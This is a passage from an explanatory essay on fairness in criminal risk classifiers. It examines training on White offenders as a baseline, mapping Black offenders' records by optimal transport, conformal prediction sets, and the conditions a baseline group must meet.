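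This experiment may not carry over to arrest records, because Ceccon and colleagues relabelled people who had not reoffended as reoffenders, and errors of that kind are unusual in such data. Police do arrest innocent people, but missed offences are more common. If police miss more offences by the advantaged group, then the disadvantaged group has the more accurate labels, and omitting it discards the better data. In the earlier example where everyone had a 20 percent chance of offending, training on the less policed group would give everyone a forecast of 5.8 percent. This would treat both groups equally, but the forecast would be further from the true 20 percent than the 9.6 percent that the other group's labels would give.

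### Whether a rule learned from one group works for another

The main objection to single-group training is that the same facts may predict different outcomes in different groups. Predictors have subgroup validity, a term Corbett-Davies and Goel take from Ian Ayres (2002), when they are equally informative in every group. Gender is the clearest example of the problem in criminal justice. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a classifier trained only on men would overestimate women's risk, and one trained only on women would underestimate men's. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women.

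When the labels are accurate, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend including group membership as a predictor or fitting a separate classifier for each group, which is the opposite of baseline training. Each classifier can then learn what an arrest record predicts in its own group. This would correct for over-policing in the arrest records, for instance by giving less weight to Black defendants' past drug arrests. The approach fails if the labels are biased, because each classifier also learns the bias in its own group's labels.

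Berk and Kuchibhotla concede much of the objection. Their statistical guarantees require Black and White offenders with the same predictors to have the same chance of a new arrest, an assumption they call "implausible and extremely difficult to demonstrate even if it were true". They accept that a White-trained classifier might underestimate Black offenders' risk of arrest. They reply that the forecast describes a world in which police treat both groups alike after release, and that no classifier can create that world.

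Their results suggest that the rule worked about equally well for both groups, as far as recorded arrests can show.

| Classifier trained on White offenders | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of no violent arrest that were wrong | 5% | 7% |
| Forecasts of a violent arrest that were wrong | 85% | 82% |
| Violent arrests that the classifier found | 56% | 64% |
| People with no violent arrest whom it wrongly flagged | 26% | 38% |

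Within each forecast category, Black offenders were slightly more likely than White offenders to be arrested for a violent crime. This would be expected if the classifier underestimated Black offenders' risk. But it could also happen with a rule that worked perfectly for both groups, because each forecast covers a range of risks and a larger share of Black offenders may be near the top of that range.

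Berk and Elzarka's tables suggest that training only on White offenders makes forecasts for Black offenders slightly less accurate. Forecasts of no arrest were wrong 31 percent of the time under pooled training and 33 percent under White-only training. The error rose from 54 to 57 percent for forecasts of non-violent arrest and from 77 to 80 percent for forecasts of violent arrest. These estimates are rough and depend on the pooled tables, which are doubtful.

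In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, the effect of omitting a group without adding label errors varied a good deal. A classifier trained only on men identified 41 percent of high-earning women, compared with 53 percent when the training data included women. With a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, the share fell from 54 to 34 percent. One likely reason is that the census data record married women as wives, a category that is almost empty among men, so the classifier had few examples from which to learn how that category relates to income.

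Other groups did better when the classifier was trained without them. Among unmarried people, the share of high earners it correctly identified rose from 29 to 37 percent. Among Black defendants in the COMPAS data, the share of non-reoffenders it correctly identified rose from 68 to 72 percent. White defendants reoffended less often in these data, so a classifier trained on them is more lenient. Its overall accuracy (averaged over reoffenders and non-reoffenders) stayed at 67 percent, so the increase doesn't mean that White defendants' records are better for learning about Black defendants.

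Image recognition provides less direct evidence that transfer can work in only one direction. *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images* (2018) reports that a classifier trained to recognise race from men's eyes lost about 14 percent of its accuracy on women's eyes, while one trained on women's eyes lost no accuracy on men's. Makeup might explain the difference, since the images of women include eyes both with and without it. If so, the more varied group is the better one to train on, whether or not it is the advantaged group.

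Training on equal numbers from each group doesn't guarantee fair results either. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) compared training on a single race, on equal numbers from four races, and on 84 mixtures in between, and found that the equal mixture did not give the most balanced results.

The face and eye studies are poor analogies for criminal records, because the labels in those studies are mostly beyond dispute. But they do show that developers have to test how well a rule transfers to other groups. That requires data from those groups, even if the classifier never trains on them. When good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, Ceccon and colleagues recommend using them for evaluation first.

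### When cleaner labels are worth the lost accuracy

A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Take people in the disadvantaged group who share the same predictors, and let *r* be the risk that their labels would show if police recorded their offences as they record the baseline group's. Let *b* be the label bias, the amount by which their actual labels overstate *r*. Let *t* be the transfer error, the amount by which the risk of baseline group members with the same predictors exceeds *r*. Given enough data, the three ways of training produce these forecasts:

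- Training on the baseline group gives *r* + *t*.
- Training on the disadvantaged group gives *r* + *b*.
- Pooled training without group membership gives *r* + (1 − *w*)*t* + *wb*, where *w* is the disadvantaged group's share of the people with those predictors.

Baseline training beats training on the disadvantaged group's own labels whenever *t* is smaller than *b* in absolute value. Suppose *r* is 20 percent, *b* is 6 points, *t* is 3 points and *w* is one half. The forecast is then 23 percent with baseline training, 26 percent with the group's own labels and 24.5 percent with pooled training, so baseline training is the most accurate. But if the disadvantaged group is riskier than its predictors suggest, *t* is negative. With *t* at −3 points, the three forecasts are 17, 26 and 21.5 percent, and pooled training is the most accurate because the two errors partly cancel.

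The developer can estimate only the difference between *b* and *t* from the test data. If a White-trained classifier forecasts a 23 percent arrest rate for a group of Black offenders and 26 percent are arrested, the 3-point gap could be label bias that the classifier correctly excluded, real risk that it missed, or a mixture of larger errors that partly offset each other. Berk and Kuchibhotla's comparison of forecasts with recorded arrests has the same limitation. The developer needs outside evidence about detection rates, such as victim surveys or self-reports, to estimate *b* and therefore *t*.

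For drug possession, that evidence suggests a large *b*, since the enforcement disparity for marijuana was more than twofold in most of the US counties studied. Baseline training could then be worthwhile even if the rule transfers rather badly. But the predictors would have to exclude past drug arrests, because the inflated records would bring back much of the label bias as transfer error. For robbery and aggravated assault, the national comparisons are compatible with equal detection rates, so *b* may be close to zero, in which case even a small transfer error would make baseline training the worse choice. Berk and his co-authors mainly wanted to forecast violent arrests, for which discarding Black offenders' labels has the least benefit.

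The size of the baseline group matters too. Berk and Elzarka could discard two thirds of their training data and still have tens of thousands of White offenders. A small court with 3,000 past cases and the same racial mix would have about 1,000 White offenders, and only about 70 of them would have a violent arrest. With so few violent arrests to learn from, a classifier's errors from chance alone would probably be larger than any label bias it avoided.

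## Mapping the disadvantaged group's records onto the baseline

A classifier trained only on White offenders, and given Black offenders' records unchanged, forecast a violent arrest for 41 percent of Black offenders and 28 percent of White offenders. The recorded rates of violent arrest were 11 and 7.5 percent, respectively. Berk and colleagues (2021; published in a journal in 2024) therefore added a second step. Before the classifier scores a Black offender, they change the offender's record so that Black offenders' records, as a group, resemble those of White offenders.

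Berk and Elzarka's earlier square-root discount changed only the counts of prior arrests, while the new step changes all 21 predictors together. In a made-up example, an 18-year-old Black offender with three prior robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might get the record of a 20-year-old White offender with one prior robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16.

### Moving one distribution onto another

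A transport map is a rule that gives every value in one distribution a new value, so that the new values follow a second distribution. Many rules can usually do this. Optimal transport chooses the one that moves values the least, usually judged by the average squared distance between old and new. In symbols, if X follows distribution P and the target is Q, optimal transport chooses the map T that minimises

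E‖X − T(X)‖²

among all maps for which T(X) follows Q.

Berk and colleagues illustrate this by moving five equally likely values (6, 10, 15, 20 and 25) onto 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30. One map matches the values in order. Another keeps 10 at 10 and moves 6 to 12.

| Original value | Matched in order | Squared change | With 10 left alone | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 36 |
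| 10 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Average | | 9 | | 12.2 |

Both maps produce the right five values, but matching in order gives a lower average squared distance because squaring gives one large move more weight than two moderate ones. With plain distance, both maps would average 2.2.

For a single predictor and squared distance, the optimal map always preserves people's rank order, so someone at the 70th percentile of their own group gets the value at the 70th percentile of the other group. In the earlier example with detection rates of 25 and 40 percent, five past offences led to an average of 1.25 arrests in group A and 2.0 in group B. If the groups offend equally, mapping group B's arrest counts onto group A's roughly removes the extra arrests caused by group B's higher detection rate.

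But the map removes any difference between the groups, whatever caused it. Suppose police detect 25 percent of offences in both groups, and members of group B have committed eight past offences on average while members of group A have committed four. Group B then averages two arrests per person and group A averages one. The map shrinks group B's counts to match group A's, and a classifier that was right about both groups now underestimates future offending in group B.

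The age gap in the arraignment data is an example of this, because younger people are more likely to commit violent crimes. Police may have inflated the arrest counts, but they didn't change offenders' ages. Raising an offender's age from 18 to 20 therefore removes a difference that probably reflects real risk. Berk and colleagues know this, and they take no position on why the groups' records differ. They argue that deciding which facts make two people similarly situated is partly a moral question. Their method in effect settles that question the same way for every predictor, by treating the whole difference between the groups as something to remove.

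### From a map to a forecast

The full procedure has four steps.

1. The developer splits the White offenders' data in two, fits the classifier to one part and keeps the other for calibration.
2. The developer takes a sample of Black and White offenders' predictors, without labels, and finds the cheapest way to move the first set onto the second.
3. The developer fits a smoother, which extends the map to people outside the sample.
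4. For a new White offender, the record goes straight into the classifier. For a new Black offender, the record goes through the map first.

White offenders get the same forecasts as they would if no Black offenders existed.

The second step is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. For each pair of one Black offender *i* and one White offender *j*, the computer calculates a weight Γ*ij*, the share of *i*'s record that it moves to *j*'s. It minimises the sum of Γ*ij* times the squared distance between the two records, while using every record equally. With 4,000 people in each group, there are 16 million weights. Berk and colleagues' computer ran out of memory at 5,000 people, so they estimated the map from 4,000 randomly chosen Black offenders, although they had data on at least ten times as many. They suggest that a developer who wants to use more data could estimate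 a map for each of several batches and average the maps.

The squared distance adds up differences in years, arrests and charges, so it depends on the units. If the developer measured age in months instead of years, a given age difference would count 144 times as much, which could change which map minimizes the total squared distance. Rescaling the predictors first avoids this dependence on units, but the developer still has to decide how much a year of age should count relative to a prior arrest.

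The third step is necessary because the next defendant may have a combination of age and prior arrests that nobody in the sample had. Berk and colleagues fitted a random forest for each of the 21 predictors, which estimates the mapped value from the person's full original record. This is practical, but it makes the mapping less precise because a random forest averages over similar people. It can also create impossible records, because averaging yes-or-no predictors such as gender and probation status can produce fractions.

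### Prediction sets in place of single forecasts

An ordinary forecast gives only the outcome that the classifier rates more probable, so a 51 percent chance of arrest and a 90 percent chance produce the same forecast. Berk and colleagues prefer conformal prediction sets, which can contain one outcome or both. If a set contains both, the classifier can't rule out either outcome at the chosen confidence level.

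To build the sets, the developer scores how surprising the actual outcome was for each White offender in the calibration data. The score is one minus the probability the classifier gave to that outcome. The developer finds a cut-off with about 95 percent of the scores at or below it. For a new person, the set includes every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7. For someone with a 20 percent chance of arrest, "no arrest" scores 0.2 and "arrest" scores 0.8, so the set contains only "no arrest". At a 45 percent chance, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, and the set contains both. At 80 percent, it contains only "arrest".

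If the new person comes from the same population as the calibration data, their score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the set has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the real outcome. This guarantee, called coverage, holds even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier returns "both" more often.

Coverage of 95 percent is only 2.5 percentage points better than a rule that always returned "no arrest" would achieve, since 92.5 percent of White offenders had no violent arrest. The guarantee is also an average over everyone, so the sets may contain fewer than 95 percent of the violent arrests, which are the outcomes courts most want to foresee.

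### How close the forecasts came

After the mapping, the two groups' distributions of the classifier's three most important predictors (age, prior violent arrests and age at first adult charge) looked the same in Berk and colleagues' histograms.

| Contents of the set, at 95 percent coverage | White offenders | Black offenders, mapped | Black offenders, mapped and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest only | 58% | 58% | 54% |
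| Arrest only | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The first two columns match almost automatically. When the two samples are the same size, an optimal plan always exists that pairs their records one to one. Each Black offender then gets a White offender's record, and the classifier returns the White offenders' forecasts in a different order. Pairing the records at random would have produced the same column, so we can't use prediction parity to check whether the map gave each person the right record.

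The last column matters most in practice, because a court would need the smoothed map for new defendants. With 4,000 Black and about 46,000 White offenders, the four-point difference is too large to be due to chance, so it presumably comes from the smoothing. Berk and colleagues calculated the difference for the same 4,000 people they had used to estimate the map, and it could be larger for others. They say they have not guaranteed parity for new data.

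The importance of the four-point difference depends on what magistrates do when a person's prediction set contains both outcomes. If they detained everyone whose set included an arrest, they would detain 42 percent of White offenders and 46 percent of Black offenders. If they detained only those whose set contained just an arrest, they would detain 3 percent of each group. Berk and colleagues suggest that magistrates could wait for more information when the set contains both outcomes.

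Many cases are uncertain. The ordinary forecast flagged 28 percent of White offenders for a violent arrest, but only 3 percent had a set with "arrest" alone, so about nine in ten of the people it flagged had a set with both outcomes. Sets with a single outcome are more reliable, but they can still be wrong. A set with both outcomes can't be, so if coverage is exactly 95 percent, all the errors fall on the 61 percent of White offenders with a single outcome, and about one in twelve of those sets is wrong.

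The 13-point racial gap before mapping and the 4-point gap after it are not directly comparable, because the first comes from ordinary forecasts and the second from prediction sets. The closest comparison is in an extra analysis, where the ordinary forecast flagged 30 percent of mapped Black offenders. The error rates there were also nearly the same for both groups. The false positive rate was 28 percent for Black offenders and 26 percent for White offenders, and the classifier missed 45 percent of violent arrests among Black offenders and 44 percent among White offenders.

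In that analysis, however, Berk and colleagues mapped the outcome labels along with the predictors. The violent arrest rate among Black offenders fell from 11 to 7.5 percent because the table no longer used their own labels. One would expect error rates to match after replacing one group's data with the other's, so the match can't show how accurate the forecasts are for Black offenders.

### Internal and external fairness

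Berk and colleagues call a classifier internally fair if it meets a fairness criterion on the recorded labels in the test data. External fairness compares the forecasts with the outcomes that would have occurred under fair treatment. In their application, these are the arrests that Black offenders would have had if police treated them after release as they treat similarly situated White offenders. Computing an external false positive rate, for example, would require identifying the Black offenders who would not have been arrested under that treatment, which nobody can do.

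Prediction parity escapes the problem because it uses only the forecasts. For the other criteria, Berk and colleagues prove that internal fairness would imply external fairness under two conditions:

- The map gives each Black offender the record that this person would really have had if White.
- No unmeasured factor links race, record and outcome. A Black offender with a given mapped record, treated by police as White, would then face the same risk of arrest as a White offender with that record.

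Neither condition is testable, since nobody lives both lives.

An unrecorded factor can easily break the first condition. Berk and colleagues imagine that having a relative in prison changes how race affects a person's record, but the database doesn't mention relatives. Suppose having such a relative adds five prior arrests to a Black offender's record, and race has no other effect. For simplicity, suppose also that the whole group is two offenders, who look like this.

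| | First offender | Second offender |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests on record | 4 | 6 |
| Relative in prison (not recorded) | No | Yes |
| Prior arrests if White | 4 | 1 |
| Prior arrests after optimal transport | 1 | 4 |

The correct map would leave the first offender at 4 and move the second from 6 to 1, for a total squared distance of 25. Optimal transport keeps the offenders in order and moves the first from 4 to 1 and the second from 6 to 4, for a total of only 13. The group ends up with the right pair of values, so prediction parity holds exactly, but both people have the wrong record, which makes the first look safer than he should and the second more dangerous.

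The second condition can fail even if every mapped record is correct. Suppose 8 percent of White offenders with a certain record are arrested for a violent crime. Black offenders whose records map onto it are more likely to live near a gang conflict, which no predictor captures. As a result, 11 percent of them would be arrested for a violent crime even if police treated them the same as White offenders, so the forecast of 8 percent is 3 percentage points too low. Mapping the records therefore doesn't remove the transfer error that affects White-only training.

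Berk and colleagues don't defend either condition. They write that, because race affects so many parts of life, claiming that no such factors exist "would in practice strain credibility". They claim only prediction parity and say they have nothing to offer on whether any individual offender is treated fairly.

The same caution applies to the 95 percent coverage. The guarantee covers a White offender's own outcome, but a Black offender's prediction set comes from White calibration data, and Berk and colleagues' algorithm guarantees only that it will contain "the corresponding white outcome". Suppose that White offenders with a certain record have a 4 percent chance of a violent arrest, and that Black offenders whose records map onto it have a 7 percent chance. The classifier returns "no arrest" for all of them, which is right for 96 percent of the White offenders and 93 percent of the Black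 offenders. If the extra 3 points come entirely from unfair policing, Berk and colleagues could reasonably blame the arrests rather than the forecast. Otherwise, the set overstates how safe these Black offenders are. A magistrate who reads "95 percent" on a Black defendant's form should know that the figure refers to outcomes for White defendants.

### Whether "the same person, but White" makes sense

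A deeper objection is that the first condition refers to a person who couldn't exist. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have argued along these lines. In their view, a person's race can't be changed while the rest of their life stays the same, because where people live, which schools they attend and how officials respond to them are part of what it means to belong to a race in the United States. If all of that stays fixed, it is unclear what has changed, but if it changes too, it is unclear why the result is still the same person, or why one imagined White life is the right comparison rather than another.

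Berk and colleagues' definitions contain a partial reply. Their counterfactual outcome is what would happen if police treated the person as White, which doesn't require the person's race to change. Police treatment can vary, since an officer can decide whether to search someone and a department can change its instructions. The question about arrests after release is therefore reasonably clear, even if nobody can observe the answer.

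The reply is less convincing for the record. Berk and colleagues define the mapped record as the one the person would have had if they were White. For prior arrests, a developer could read this as the arrests the person would have had if police had always treated them as White. That reading makes no sense for age, because police treatment doesn't affect how old someone is.

A developer could also drop the counterfactual and present the map as a policy for giving two groups the same distribution of forecasts. This is consistent with Berk and colleagues' focus on groups, and it avoids the objection. But a magistrate decides about one person at a time, and the policy doesn't justify giving a particular defendant a particular White offender's record.

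### Maps that follow causes

One response is to change only the parts of the record that race has affected unfairly. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They then adjust the variables one at a time, causes before effects. In their example, a woman with more education than 60 percent of women is given the education level of a man with more education than 60 percent of men. The method then finds her salary rank among women with her original education and gives her the salary at that rank among men with her new education.

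The developer can exempt variables from adjustment if the group difference through them seems fair. Plečko and Meinshausen call these resolving variables. Which variables qualify depends on the classifier's purpose. They would perhaps count physical strength as resolving when an employer hires people for physical work, but not when a college selects students for athletics training. In risk assessment, a developer could exempt age and adjust only arrests. The younger group would then still get more forecasts of violence, so prediction parity would usually fail, but the developer would have a stated reason for the remaining gap.

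Exempting a variable can bring back some of the unfairness. In a linear example, Plečko and Meinshausen show that a resolving variable with no effect on the outcome can still get a weight in the classifier, because it is correlated with group membership and the training labels still reflect the group difference that the method has removed from the other predictors. They solve this by adjusting the training labels as well. Training only on the baseline group also avoids the problem, since those labels contain no difference between groups. This is a good reason to combine Berk and colleagues' first step with Plečko and Meinshausen's map.

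Plečko and Meinshausen admit that nobody can verify their counterfactuals. They prove that the forecasts are fair at the group level even if the counterfactuals are wrong. When there are no resolving variables, group-level fairness means prediction parity. Fairness to individuals requires the counterfactuals to be right.

*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) explains when optimal transport has a causal justification. Infinitely many maps connect two continuous distributions, and requiring the map to keep people in order identifies a single map only when there is one variable. With several variables, optimal transport, adjusting the variables in sequence, and matching a multivariate version of percentiles are all ways to extend the idea of keeping order, but they generally give different answers. Treating any of them as the counterfactual requires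 causal assumptions that no experiment can test.

Optimal transport gives the correct answer if race shifts everybody's record by the same amount. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) shows that optimal transport agrees with a common class of linear causal models, and *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) draws a similar connection. If policing added exactly two arrests to every Black offender's record, optimal transport would recover the record each should have had. It failed for the two offenders above because race added nothing to one record and five arrests to the other.

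*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) combines the two approaches by applying optimal transport to one variable at a time along a causal graph. The order of the variables can affect the result. The mapping raised one simulated person's score from 18 percent to 61 percent if the first variable caused the second, and to 56 percent if the second caused the first. Ordinary optimal transport, which ignores the order, also gave about 56 percent.

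With real data, the maps sometimes give similar results. When Fernandes Machado and colleagues predicted law students' grades with a classifier that didn't use race, all three methods of mapping Black students' records onto White students' raised Black students' average score by 18 or 19 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, the results differed widely. The table shows the results of mapping non-White defendants' records and then applying a classifier that didn't use race.

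| Records that went into the classifier | Average change in score | Reoffenders flagged | Non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White defendants, original | | 61% | 25% |
| Optimal transport | −9 points | 35% | 14% |
| Plečko and Meinshausen's method | −5 points | 47% | 17% |
| Sequential transport | 0 points | 62% | 38% |
| White defendants, original | | 40% | 15% |

A non-White defendant who didn't reoffend had a 14 percent chance of a wrong forecast under one map and a 38 percent chance under another. The sequential map seems to have failed, because its figures are far from those of White defendants, whose records it was supposed to reproduce. The theory behind the method assumes continuous variables, but the COMPAS predictors include categories and several counts of juvenile offences. Fernandes Machado and colleagues deal with categories by drawing them at random from estimated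 probabilities. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) proposes a form of transport designed for categories, which ordinary optimal transport handles less naturally. Criminal records consist largely of counts and categories, so a developer should try more than one map and check how many people's forecasts change between them.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) offers a way to avoid erasing real differences between groups. Under its assumptions, a forecast is fair if prediction parity holds among people who share an underlying characteristic, which the developer works out from each person's record and group. In the example with detection rates of 25 and 40 percent, that characteristic could be the number of past offences. People with five past offences would then have the same distribution of forecasts in both groups, but a group with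 more past offences could still get more forecasts of arrest overall. This is probably closer to what most people mean by correcting for over-policing. However, the developer needs to know how policing affected the records, so the difficulty is again measuring detection rates.

### Maps to a shared average

Other methods move every group to a common middle. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the predictions and leaves the records unchanged. It finds where a person's prediction ranks within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in each group, and averages these predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population.

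Suppose two thirds of offenders are Black, as in the arraignment data. At the 80th percentile of risk within each group, a Black offender has a forecast of 15 percent and a White offender has a forecast of 9 percent. Weighting these forecasts by group share gives both offenders ⅔ × 15 + ⅓ × 9 = 13 percent, whereas using White offenders as the baseline would give both 9 percent. Chzhen and colleagues prove that their weighted average satisfies prediction parity with the smallest possible squared error. But that error is measured against predictions of the recorded outcome, so minimising it keeps forecasts close to labels that may be biased. Cotton used the same weights for pay. They make forecasts depend on a court's racial mix, as do sentencing guidelines that preserve the average sentence.

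In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) adjust the records, as Berk and colleagues do, but map every racial group onto the distribution of all groups combined. They argue that nobody knows how much of the racial difference in rearrest reflects real offending, so a developer should start by assuming that the groups are equally risky. They used the Broward County data, with age, sex and four counts of earlier offences as predictors, and then trained a random forest on everyone.

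| | Before mapping | After mapping |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all defendants | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate, African-American defendants | 24% | 18% |
| False positive rate, Caucasian defendants | 13% | 22% |
| False positive rate, Hispanic defendants | 12% | 19% |

The forecasts became nearly independent of race and predicted rearrest almost as accurately as before. The AUC is informative here in a way that Berk and colleagues' parity figures aren't, because randomly pairing the records would have lowered it sharply. Johndrow and Lum caution that it still measures accuracy against labels they consider biased. The average baseline also made White and Hispanic defendants who were not rearrested much more likely to get a high-risk forecast.

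The choice of target distribution hardly matters in Johndrow and Lum's method. A random forest uses only the order of values, so it gives the same forecasts whether the mapped records resemble White defendants' records or everyone's. The labels set the level of risk, and Johndrow and Lum train on all groups' labels. Berk and colleagues fit the classifier before they map anything, so the target is crucial in their method. A developer therefore can't get a White baseline just by mapping every record onto White defendants' records and then training on everyone.

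Johndrow and Lum also discuss a much simpler way to reach parity, which is to label the riskiest *x* percent of each group as high-risk. With the White-trained classifier, this would mean flagging the 28 percent of Black offenders with the highest scores, since the classifier flags 28 percent of White offenders. This method needs no map of 21 predictors, no smoothing and no limit of 4,000 cases, and it can't reverse the order in which the classifier ranks two people from the same group. Johndrow and Lum prefer to adjust the data because an agency can then release the adjusted data to several developers and get parity from whatever models they build, and because adjustment also works for continuous characteristics such as parental income. Neither advantage matters much when a court has one classifier and two groups.

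## What must be shown before a group serves as the standard

Giving Black offenders the forecasts that White offenders get is an improvement only if the White offenders' treatment is worth copying. Berk and colleagues say that a developer can choose another baseline, including two or more groups together, if the choice can be "justified in subject-matter terms". They don't list what the justification has to contain, but it needs to establish at least six things:

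1. The group's labels are reasonably fair for this outcome in this place.
2. The group's treatment is right, and not merely lenient.
3. The group includes enough people like those the classifier will score.
4. The predictors mean the same thing in the baseline group as in the other groups.
5. The group is not so mixed that its average describes few of its members.
6. The facts that make two people similarly situated are defensible ones.

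Showing that a group is advantaged establishes none of these, and researchers disagree on what "advantaged" means. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) calls a group privileged if its members are more likely to get the favourable label, such as a low risk of reoffending. *FairPOT* (2025) looks at how well the classifier ranks people across groups. Women tend to get lower risk scores than men, so *Whence Is A Model Fair?* would count them as privileged. But a woman who reoffends may rank below a man who doesn't, and if this happens more often than the reverse, *FairPOT* counts women as disadvantaged. Both definitions depend on recorded labels, so neither can show that the labels are fair. Berk and colleagues provisionally assume White advantage, based on research about privilege and on what stakeholders commonly say.

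### Fair labels and treatment worth copying

Comparisons with outside measures such as victims' reports suggest that arrests for robbery and aggravated assault are decent labels for Black and White offenders, and that drug arrests are not. A developer still has to repeat the comparison for the police department in question. Berk and colleagues rely on a quicker argument, that over-policing is unlikely to have inflated White offenders' records. Even if so, police may have missed many of the offences that White people committed. Using convictions as labels wouldn't help much, because most cases end in a negotiated guilty plea, and Berk and colleagues note that both bargaining tactics and race can affect the result.

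One suggested baseline combines White and Asian offenders. The developer would then need evidence about Asian offenders as well, because a comparison of Black and White arrest rates doesn't cover them. In England, police offered Asian drug suspects an alternative to prosecution more often than they did White suspects. If a US police department were similarly lenient in arresting Asian people, the combined baseline would mix two levels of leniency. Suppose that 20 percent of each group offend, and that police catch 40 percent of the White offenders and 20 percent of the Asian ones. The labels then show rates of 8 and 4 percent. If Asian people make up a twentieth of the baseline, including them lowers the overall rate only to 7.8 percent. But if half the people with a certain kind of record are Asian, the forecast for everyone with that kind of record drops to 6 percent.

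Labels can be free of over-policing and still reflect treatment that nobody should copy. Berk and colleagues set a low bar, writing that the classifier may have significant defects and "must just be the customary procedure for Whites in a particular jurisdiction". Because customs can be wrong, a better test is whether officials would defend the baseline group's detection rate as a policy for everyone. Many people would be happy for police to arrest Black marijuana users as rarely as White ones, but far fewer would want every department to copy a suburb where officers seldom arrest husbands who hit their wives.

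Low arrest counts can't show whether police were right to be lenient with a group, but evidence about what happened afterwards might. If the people whom police let go rarely hurt anyone later, the leniency was probably right. If hospital records or repeated emergency calls from the same addresses suggest that they often did, using the group as a baseline would extend the mistake to other groups. Berk and colleagues point out that any improvement to the classifier for White offenders would also benefit Black offenders. The classifier's errors would carry over in the same way.

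### Enough comparable cases

A classifier can learn little about kinds of people who are missing from its training data. Berk and colleagues' data included too few people with more than about 40 prior arrests for violence to draw any conclusions about them. Few defendants have such long records, but courts are likely to worry most about those who do.

The developer can count how many baseline members resemble each kind of person the classifier will score. Estimating a 10 percent risk to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 380 people with similar records. Fewer can be enough if the classifier also uses data from people with slightly different records, but then the forecast depends on those people being similar enough.

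Berk and colleagues raise a related problem with using people from affluent areas as the baseline. Gang membership might be a risk factor only in poor neighbourhoods, and a classifier trained elsewhere would not include it. Suppose that 30 percent of gang members in poor neighbourhoods have a new violent arrest, compared with 8 percent of other offenders with similar records. An affluent training set of 10,000 people might contain ten gang members. A training procedure designed to avoid fitting chance patterns could easily leave out a factor with so few cases, and the classifier would then forecast a risk of about 8 percent for gang members everywhere.

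If gang members in affluent areas are rare but just as dangerous as those in poor areas, the developer only needs more data, which could come from earlier years or nearby counties. But if gang membership means something different in a rich suburb, perhaps because no rival gang is nearby, a model trained on even a million records from affluent areas would make wrong predictions for a poor neighbourhood.

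Optimal transport can hide the shortage of comparable cases. If the map replaces the records of gang members from poor areas with those of affluent offenders, nearly all of the gang members will appear to be non-members, and the classifier will never score a record unlike those it was trained on. The developer therefore needs to look for comparable cases before mapping anything.

### Whether the predictors mean the same thing

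Predictors often lack subgroup validity because the records leave out something that differs between groups. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a caesarean. The original version used race and gave White women higher chances of success than Black or Hispanic women. Coots and colleagues think race was probably standing in for missing facts such as income, education and access to health care. If so, a calculator trained only on White women would be too optimistic for other women with the same recorded characteristics. A newer version without race is about as accurate overall, but its developers didn't report its accuracy for each group, which a developer choosing a baseline would need to know.

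One way to test this claim is to add the missing facts to the calculator. If income and access to care account for the difference between groups, a rule learned from one group should work much better for the others once it includes those facts.

Arrests are harder to test because differences between groups may come from biased labels. A sensible first test uses an offence with more trustworthy labels. Suppose that, within one department, prior record predicts robbery arrests equally well for Black and White offenders but predicts drug arrests differently. Drug policing is then a more likely explanation than a general difference in what a prior record means. The inference isn't certain, since robbery and drug use have different causes, but it is better than assuming the predictors work equally well for everyone.

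### Groups that are too mixed

Berk and colleagues suggest that a developer could treat Hispanic as well as Black offenders as if they were White. They caution that Hispanic offenders are a varied group that includes people of Cuban or Puerto Rican descent. In their view, such differences matter if they affect how the justice system treats people or have legal consequences. Country of origin might well matter, while marital status probably doesn't.

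An average can hide these differences. Suppose police catch 15 percent of the offences by one half of a group and 45 percent of those by the other half, so the group's average detection rate is 30 percent. If the baseline group's rate is also 30 percent, comparing the two averages will show no difference, even though police catch offences by one half of the first group three times as often as offences by the other half.

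The baseline group can also combine people whom police treat differently. White offenders in one state may include residents of rich suburbs and poor rural towns, and some agencies record most Hispanic people as White. A developer can split the baseline group by area, income or descent and compare detection rates and forecasting errors across the subgroups. If these vary as much within the baseline group as between it and the disadvantaged group, being White is a poor guide to how police treat someone. The developer could use a narrower baseline, but this would leave fewer cases to learn from.

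Lung specialists have run into the same difficulty. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, the patients recorded as Black included an unknown number of immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean, as well as Black Americans with long family histories in the United States. *Going beyond the means* criticises widely used lung equations for including data from Black Americans but not capturing the variation across Africa.

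### Who counts as similarly situated

Berk and colleagues used 21 of about 70 possible predictors. They dropped postal codes because these usually revealed an offender's race, and employment and marital status because people objected to judging offenders by their way of life. Like Berk and Elzarka, they left out arrests for minor offences and juvenile records, the latter on the grounds that youthful impulsiveness doesn't necessarily indicate long-term criminality.

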